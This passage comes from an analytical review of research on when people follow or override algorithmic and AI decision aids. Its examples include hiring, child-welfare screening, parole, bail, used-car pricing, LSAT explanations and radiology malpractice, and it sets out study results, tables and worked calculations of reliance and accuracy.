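Employers have a simpler goal, and *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found a similar pattern among hiring managers. The study covered 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job and had introduced an online test. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst, and managers could hire anyone they liked. Half of all workers left within about three months, so the firms cared a lot about how long people stayed.

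The test was useful: workers hired after its introduction stayed about 25 percent longer. But managers often overrode it. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired, and they adjusted for the mix of applicants and the number of jobs. Workers stayed 6 to 7 percent less time for each standard deviation increase in their manager's exception rate. We would expect the opposite if managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful.

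The researchers could not observe how long rejected applicants would have stayed. As a partial substitute, they used applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed 4 percent longer than that yellow applicant, a difference that could be due to chance. Green and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed 14 and 12 percent longer than the red applicant, respectively.

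Neither comparison is as strong as random assignment. The applicants hired later may have been better than those who were never hired. Hoffman and colleagues also had no record of job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants turned the job down. The results held when they looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, when this is less likely.

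Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers. At the six firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired faster workers. However, the managers in the study rarely supervised the people they hired, and the jobs involved a single repetitive task. A manager who will work with the new employee on something complicated may know more things that a test can't measure.

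### When the aid's score is wrong

The best-known evidence in favour of overrides comes from a computer error in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk of a child being removed from home was 18 or more, staff could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool some wrong information, mostly by replacing real values with zeros.

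In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that staff had seen in 11,802 reports with correctly recalculated ones. Staff decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of families whose correct score was higher, and about 30 percent of the others. When the displayed score called for an investigation, staff investigated 66 percent of the time overall, but only 57 percent when the correct score would not have required it.

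Staff could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records. They may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the tool, because someone who ignored the score and read the records carefully would also make decisions that matched the correct score. Staff did not ignore the score completely, since they investigated 71 percent of the highest-risk families after the tool arrived, up from 58 percent before. But they may have paid little attention to scores in the middle of the range. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that caseworkers paid more attention to extreme scores.

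De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly judged decisions by the tool's corrected score, which is itself only a prediction. They also had a more independent measure, which was whether social workers offered a family services. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose risk the tool had understated and to 15 percent of the others. Nobody knows how many of the families that staff did not investigate would have needed services.

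Staff had to consider recent investigations and limited resources as well as the score, so a worker could trust the corrected score and still reasonably decide against an investigation.

### Stricter supervision of parolees

In Georgia, a risk score recommends how closely to supervise people on parole, and parole officers can override it. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 parolees whose scores were close to the boundary between two levels of supervision. When officers chose stricter supervision than the score recommended, the rate of new arrests within three years was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower, depending on which other factors the researchers adjusted for. When officers chose more lenient supervision, the rate did not change significantly.

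Assamidanov and Powell say they use the random assignment of officers to parolees. But their main calculation compares parolees whose officers overrode the score with parolees whose officers followed it, and officers did not override scores at random. The researchers argue that officers probably chose stricter supervision for people they considered dangerous, which would make the true benefit larger than it appears. The parolees' records give mixed support for this argument.

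| Average per parolee | Officer followed the score | Stricter override | More lenient override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at release | 31.9 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Earlier felony arrests | 5.6 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Earlier drug arrests | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Earlier property arrests | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Earlier violent arrests | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Arrested again within three years | 62% | 55% | 63% |

Officers were stricter with people who had more arrests for violence. But these people were also slightly older and had fewer arrests of most other kinds, so they may have been less likely to be arrested again for any offence, however strictly they were supervised. Adjusting for these differences helps only as far as the records capture them.

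Even if stricter supervision did reduce arrests, officers may not have been good at choosing who needed it. If stricter supervision lowered everyone's risk by five points, an officer who chose people by tossing a coin would get the same benefit. To show that officers' judgment improves on the score alone, a study would have to find that stricter supervision helped the people they chose more than it would have helped others with the same score.

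### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict between the bail and child-welfare studies comes from the different kinds of mistakes the aids made. The hotline's tool had wrong inputs, and staff could see the right ones. The bail algorithm made mistakes mainly because nobody can foresee exactly who will miss court. Judges had its inputs too, but checking them could not show which low-risk defendants would miss court. Someone who is good at correcting faulty data can therefore still be poor at improving a forecast.

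The measure of success also differs. In the bail study it is whether judges released the right people, and in the parole study it is whether closer supervision worked. Both findings could be true of the same officials, who might be poor at identifying high-risk people but run an effective supervision programme.

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a bail risk score alone tended to do worse than the judge. The trial and the bail study seem to reach opposite conclusions, even though both concern pretrial release and use missed court dates and new crimes as outcomes.

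The two studies differ in whether they compare judges and algorithms at the same level of strictness. In cases where the judge did not see the Dane County score, the score recommended cash bail 36 percent of the time and the judge required it 25 percent of the time. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the score's recommendations as they stood, so its strictness counted against it. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

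Suppose 10 of 100 defendants would commit misconduct if released. A score ranks those 10 at the top but recommends requiring bail from the 40 riskiest, so it makes 30 mistakes. A judge requires bail from 15 people, including 7 of the 10. She makes 11 mistakes, 8 by requiring bail unnecessarily and 3 by not requiring it when she should have. Her decisions are better than the score's recommendations, even though its ranking is perfect and hers is not. She is right to override many of its recommendations to require bail, but she would do better if she used its ranking to decide which ones.

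## What raises agreement, and whether decisions improve

People who wrongly reject advice from a reliable aid would do better if they agreed with it more often. Designers try to increase agreement by adding explanations or showing the aid's level of confidence. Voters, lawmakers and juries can have a similar effect by raising the penalty for disagreeing. To judge any of these measures, one has to look separately at changes in how often people follow correct advice and how often they override wrong advice.

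If people follow correct advice more often but override wrong advice less often, by about the same amount, they are only agreeing more. This improves their decisions when the aid is good and worsens them when it is bad. If they follow correct advice more often and also override wrong advice more often, they have become more discerning, and their decisions improve however reliable the aid is.

### The used-car experiment

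In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured both changes among 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each person looked at 16 advertisements with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. The language model GPT-5.1 gave advice on every car. Three car experts determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the model was right about exactly 75 percent of them. Participants never learned whether they or the model had been right.

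Everyone saw the model's overall verdict. Some people also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one based on the specifications. Others also saw a short written explanation, and others saw both additions, with an explanation for each verdict. Each group had 60 people.

| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Agreement rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
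| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 65% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.3% | 70% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 69% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 35.4% | 74% | 66.9% |

The fullest display raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, almost entirely because people agreed with the model more. The gap between how often they followed correct advice and wrong advice widened by only about one point. If it had not widened at all, the same rise in agreement would still have added about 4.6 points. Even with this display, people were 8 points less accurate than they would have been if they had accepted every verdict.

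With a less reliable aid, the same change in behaviour could do harm. The fullest display made people follow correct advice 9.6 points more often and override wrong advice 8.4 points less often. For an aid with reliability $p$, the change in accuracy, in percentage points, would therefore be

$$9.6p-8.4(1-p)$$

This is zero when $p$ is 8.4/18, or about 47 percent.

| Aid's reliability | Change in accuracy from the fullest display |
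|---|---|
| 90% | +7.8 points |
| 75% (as in the experiment) | +5.1 points |
| 60% | +2.4 points |
| 40% | −1.2 points |

Only the 75 percent row comes from the experiment. The other rows are calculated from its published rates, assuming that people would respond to the displays the same way whatever the aid's reliability. That may be wrong, since people might notice that a poor aid keeps giving strange answers. The 47 percent figure is also imprecise because the fall in overriding could be due to chance when all four groups are compared ($p=0.218$). If the displays had no effect on overriding, they would help with an aid of any reliability.

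The evidence of harm is stronger for the separate verdicts than for the explanations. People who saw separate verdicts overrode wrong advice 35.8 percent of the time, compared with 41.9 percent for those who did not ($p=0.040$). Explanations lowered that rate only from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations also led people to follow correct advice more often, 74.6 percent of the time instead of 69.9, but this is not a sign of better discernment, because Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that explanations increased agreement more when the advice was right than when it was wrong.

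The separate verdicts were supposed to help people catch errors, since a buyer has a reason to look again if the photographs suggest a fair price and the specifications suggest an inflated one. But seeing the two verdicts conflict hardly changed people's decisions. When people saw that the verdicts matched, they followed correct advice 80.0 percent of the time, up from 70.8, and overrode wrong advice 25.0 percent of the time, down from 37.5. For the cars with matching verdicts, the same calculation gives a break-even reliability of about 58 percent.

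Participants seem to have treated matching verdicts as confirmation, although the researchers had made the model equally reliable whether its verdicts matched or not. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Designers could show separate verdicts only when they conflict. That would remove the false reassurance, but this experiment gives no reason to think it would help people spot errors. Conflict might be a more useful warning in a system where it predicts mistakes, especially if users know that it does.

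### Explanations and displayed confidence

A reader can work through a logical argument and find the faulty step, but can't check what a car is worth from an explanation of why it seems overpriced. This may be why explanations did much better in an experiment by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Eighty people each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from a language model that was right on six of them. One group saw only the model's answers. The other groups also saw its explanation, an explanation by a human expert, or the probability the model gave to each option.

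| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

("Corrected" means that the person rejected the wrong answer and also picked the right one, which is harder than overriding advice in a yes-or-no task.)

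Showing people the model's explanations made them at least 20 points more likely both to follow correct advice and to correct wrong advice. They agreed with the model more often and were better at telling when it was wrong. Only this group beat the model's 60 percent accuracy. Showing people the probabilities mostly made them more sceptical. They followed correct advice 7.5 points less often and corrected wrong advice 7.5 points more often, which slightly lowered their accuracy because most of the advice was correct.

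Each group had only 20 people, with four wrong answers each to correct, so the difference between 47.5 and 27.5 percent is 38 corrections against 22. The published test statistics for corrections and overall accuracy are identical to the last digit, probably because of a copying error, so the statistical evidence for better correction is hard to assess. The evidence for a gain in accuracy is clearer because separate comparisons with each of the other groups support it.

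The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles in which people had to work out a missing panel. In a study of 100 people, those without help solved 24.6 percent of the puzzles. The groups with an aid that was right 60 percent of the time solved between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, and no display did reliably better than showing the answer alone. People who saw a language model's explanations followed 84.2 percent of correct answers and corrected 16.2 percent of wrong ones. People who saw probabilities followed 75.8 percent of correct answers and corrected 37.5 percent of wrong ones. The probabilities may have helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, but the differences between displays could be due to chance. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different models, so one group may have faced mistakes that were easier to spot.

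In a smaller study, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 people an aid's answer to each puzzle, then an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8 percent, after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation. A designer who measured only users' confidence would therefore have concluded that the explanations were working.

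### Support that adapts to the user's trust

A single display may suit some users and mislead others, because some need encouragement to take the aid seriously and others need a warning. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to give users whichever they needed at the time. Participants solved 30 problems in a row. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the aid's answer and stated confidence, answered again, and learned which answers were right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 10.

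Doctors' trust in the study predicted what they did next. They accepted 26 percent of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent when it was higher.

In one test, 60 people answered school science questions with help from a small language model. Half of them used an adaptive version, which gave an argument for its answer when the user's trust was below 5 and reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. The figures below cover only problems where the person's first answer differed from the model's.

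| | Ordinary model | Adaptive model |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice when trust was low | 34.9% | 55.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice when trust was high | 43.6% | 57.6% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The first two rows could improve without people getting better at telling good advice from bad, if they simply agreed more when they had been too suspicious and less when they had been too trusting. But Srinivasan and Thomason also added the share of correct advice rejected to the share of wrong advice accepted, across all moments of low or high trust. A general rise in agreement would not change this sum, because it lowers the first share and raises the second by the same amount. The sum fell from 83.5 to 68.2 percent, which suggests that people did get better at telling good advice from bad.

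This comparison is less reliable than a fully randomized one, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two versions but not to moments of low trust. The adaptive model may have changed who lost trust and when, so the people in the low-trust rows may differ between the two versions in other ways.

Giving the same arguments all the time worked less well, and doctors who always saw an argument for the aid's diagnosis did worse than doctors who saw none. Other experiments by the same researchers tried delays instead of arguments. Making highly trusting users wait ten seconds before answering reduced their acceptance of wrong advice. Showing distrustful users a message that the AI was "thinking", when it was doing no extra reasoning, did not help.

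Outside an experiment, an aid would rarely have a measure of its user's trust. The researchers tried to infer trust from the record of right and wrong answers, but could not reliably identify moments of low or high trust. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, or never find out. High trust is also sometimes justified. If an aid is much more accurate than its user, raising doubts about it whenever her trust is high could lead her to reject good advice.

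### Letting people adjust the aid's output

Some people will use an aid if they can change its answer a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and their own. People chose the imperfect model much more often when they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. They still chose it more often when only small adjustments were allowed, which suggests that they wanted some control but did not need much.

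Numerical forecasts can be wrong by a little or a lot, so this result does not divide neatly into correct advice followed and wrong advice overridden. But people can benefit without knowing when the model is wrong. Suppose a model's forecast is off by 12 points, a person's own would have been off by 20, and she may adjust the model's by up to 5. Even if she moves it 5 points in the wrong direction, her error is 17, still less than it would have been without the model. A tight limit on adjustments protects a good model's accuracy, but it would also stop someone with strong private information from correcting a forecast that is badly wrong.

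### Judges before an election

Public pressure can raise agreement without helping people judge the advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, those seeking re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Soon after the election, they went back to releasing people as before. Rates of pretrial misconduct changed little.

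The temporary change suggests that judges were responding to the risk of bad publicity, not to a new belief that the algorithm was right. Voters may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but nobody can identify the detained defendants who would have behaved well. An approaching election therefore gives judges a reason to accept advice to detain, even if the advice is wrong.

Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny does not make judges use algorithms more effectively. The misconduct figures are fairly weak evidence for that, because they might not reflect even a useful change. The algorithm recommended detention for 20 percent of defendants, and judges released 67 percent of those anyway. If the release rate for this group fell by 10 points before an election, judges would detain two more people out of every 100 defendants. If one in five of those additional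 detainees would have committed misconduct, the overall misconduct rate would fall by only 0.4 percentage points. The data include 9,513 cases before 17 judges who stood for re-election, over almost three years. That is too few cases to detect such a small change reliably.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

An official recommendation can change decisions even when it contains no new information. Until June 2011, judges in Kentucky could hear whether a risk score put a defendant at low, moderate or high risk of misconduct. A new law then recommended that judges not require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring method stayed the same. Judges could still require money bail if they gave a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

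Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimated the recommendation's effect from about 131,000 cases. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share who did not have to post money rose 15 percentage points from a base of 31 percent. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation.

Part of that increase might have come from the scores themselves, because the new law also required judges to consider them. Albright used the change in decisions at the boundary between low and moderate risk to estimate that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright found that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for defendants just below the high-risk boundary, an increase of 30 to 40 percent from a base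 of 16 percent. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors, and judges hardly needed a score to recognise these people as low risk.

The likely explanation is that recommendations protect judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she can say that she followed the state's recommendation. The study did not measure judges' motives, but the results fit this explanation much better than the idea that recommendations influence people only by informing them.

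Even after the change, judges required money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the pretrial release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

None of this shows whether decisions improved, because Albright's main results concern bail decisions, not what defendants did afterwards. It is also hard to say which decisions were correct, because the same predictions could support different recommendations. The score ran from 0 to 24, and the state recommended leniency for everyone below 14, which covered 90 percent of cases. A cutoff of 4 would have matched how lenient judges already were. A judge who rejected a recommendation may therefore have accepted the prediction and disagreed only about how much risk to take.

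### Doctors, juries and malpractice

Doctors may be penalized for disagreeing with a decision aid, rather than protected for agreeing with it as Kentucky's judges were. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reports that mock jurors were more likely to side against radiologists who had disagreed with an AI system. The study, by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

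*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung abnormality and whose patient had come to serious harm. In the brain-bleed case, 56 percent sided against the radiologist when the story did not mention AI, and 50 percent did when the AI had also missed the bleed. Bettelheim reports that 72.9 percent did when the AI had found the bleed. In the lung case, 78.7 percent sided against the radiologist when the AI had found the abnormality.

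When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Jurors who knew the AI's error rate also sided against the radiologist less often when the radiologist and the AI had disagreed.

The jurors saw disagreement only in cases where the AI was right. A radiologist can be sued for an omission error but gets no legal credit for correctly dismissing a false alarm, because those cases don't go to court. A cautious doctor might respond by ordering another scan every time the AI finds something. With the alarm in the earlier example, which was right 16 percent of the time, she would order about five unnecessary scans for each sick patient she found. That might be worthwhile if the disease is dangerous and the scan is cheap, but a doctor who mainly fears being sued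 may not weigh the danger against the cost.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, by Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), suggests that the pressure to agree with an AI depends on what it recommends. They asked 2,808 people to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. An AI had recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

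| Who judged | Accepted advice to give standard dose | Rejected advice to give standard dose | Accepted advice to give nonstandard dose | Rejected advice to give nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

All three groups judged the doctor more harshly for rejecting advice that matched standard care. When the AI recommended something unusual, accepting and rejecting its advice made little difference. (Tacconelli and colleagues call these ratings equivalent, but their test would have allowed a difference of almost half a standard deviation.)

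A doctor who rejects standard advice from an AI also departs from ordinary practice, so those ratings mix two effects. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is more informative. American adults rated a doctor who gave the nonstandard dose 0.42 points higher if the AI had recommended it, and German physicians rated her 0.76 points higher. For German adults, the AI's support made almost no difference. At least among American adults and German physicians, agreeing with an AI gives a doctor some protection even when she departs from standard care.

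The legal penalty for disagreeing with an AI may also depend on how the doctor reached her decision. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study in which 282 mock jurors considered a case where an AI correctly flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly found no bleed. Nearly 75 percent of jurors faulted the radiologist when she had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53 percent when she had read it both before and after.

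A hospital could therefore make it safer for radiologists to disagree with the aid by having them read each scan twice. The jurors judged an invented case, so their judgments don't show whether this would also improve radiologists' decisions. A second reading might catch something the first missed, but committing to an answer first can also make people more reluctant to change it.

### Assigning cases to the person or the aid

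If people are bad at combining an aid's advice with their own judgement, one solution is to stop asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this for radiology, with the aid deciding some cases alone and radiologists deciding others without seeing its predictions. Agreement would then no longer matter, because nobody would have to accept or reject advice.

An invented example shows how this can help. An aid is confident about 60 of 100 scans and uncertain about the other 40. As in the radiology experiment, its advice helps the doctor when the aid is confident and misleads her when the aid is uncertain. The table gives the number of correct diagnoses.

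| Who decides | Aid confident (60 scans) | Aid uncertain (40 scans) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 48 | 30 | 78 |
| Aid alone | 58 | 24 | 82 |
| Doctor, after seeing the aid's advice | 53 | 28 | 81 |
| Aid when confident, doctor alone otherwise | 58 | 30 | 88 |

The last arrangement is the best because the doctor cannot reject the aid's good answers on the first 60 scans or be misled by its poor answers on the other 40.

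Cohen and colleagues estimated what a similar rule would have done in their visual-puzzle experiment. The rule accepted the aid's answer when the aid rated it likelier than the next most probable answer by a large enough margin, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. It would have raised accuracy from 60.5 to 69.5 percent. The share of correct advice followed would have risen from 75.8 to 95.0 percent, but the share of wrong advice corrected would have fallen from 37.5 to 31.2 percent, because the aid's answer was sometimes wrong even when the margin was large.

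This result was calculated afterwards from the answers of 20 people, none of whom worked under the rule. They had seen the aid's probabilities on every puzzle, so the result does not show how well the rule would work if people handled the uncertain cases unaided.

Dividing cases between the aid and people has drawbacks that such a calculation leaves out. When the aid decides alone, nobody can notice if it uses the wrong patient's data. People who see only difficult cases may lose practice on ordinary ones. The approach also depends on how well the aid's confidence predicts its accuracy, which a hospital would have to keep checking as its patients and equipment change.

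### Withholding advice that is likely to be wrong

A milder option is to let the person make every decision but show her the aid's advice only when it is likely to help. This is different from waiting until the advice is more likely right than wrong. In a yes-or-no task, let $x$ be the share of disagreements in which the aid is right, for some recognisable type of case. Showing the advice improves accuracy if

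$$x\cdot\text{RAIR}>(1-x)(1-\text{RSR})$$

The left side counts the errors the advice corrects, and the right side counts the correct answers it makes wrong. In the ten datasets Berger and colleagues combined, people adopted the aid's answer in 34 percent of disagreements when it was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. At those rates, showing the advice helps on average when $x$ is above 0.20/0.54, or 37 percent. If the aid were right in 45 percent of disagreements, its advice would still help on average, because people reject its wrong answers more often than its right ones. If it were right in only 30 percent, showing the advice would correct about 10 errors per 100 disagreements and cause 14.

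The threshold depends on the user. Someone who switches equally often to right and wrong answers should see the advice only when $x$ is above 50 percent. A system would therefore need data on how its users behave and on how accurate they and the aid are on each type of case.

Users may change their behaviour when the aid sometimes gives no advice. Wolczynski and colleagues found that occasional abstention affected how people treated the remaining advice, but their AI abstained at random, so the experiment did not test the effect of withholding the worst advice. Users could also take missing advice as a sign that nothing is wrong. A radiologist who sees no mark on a scan needs to know whether the program found nothing or gave no result because its confidence was too low.
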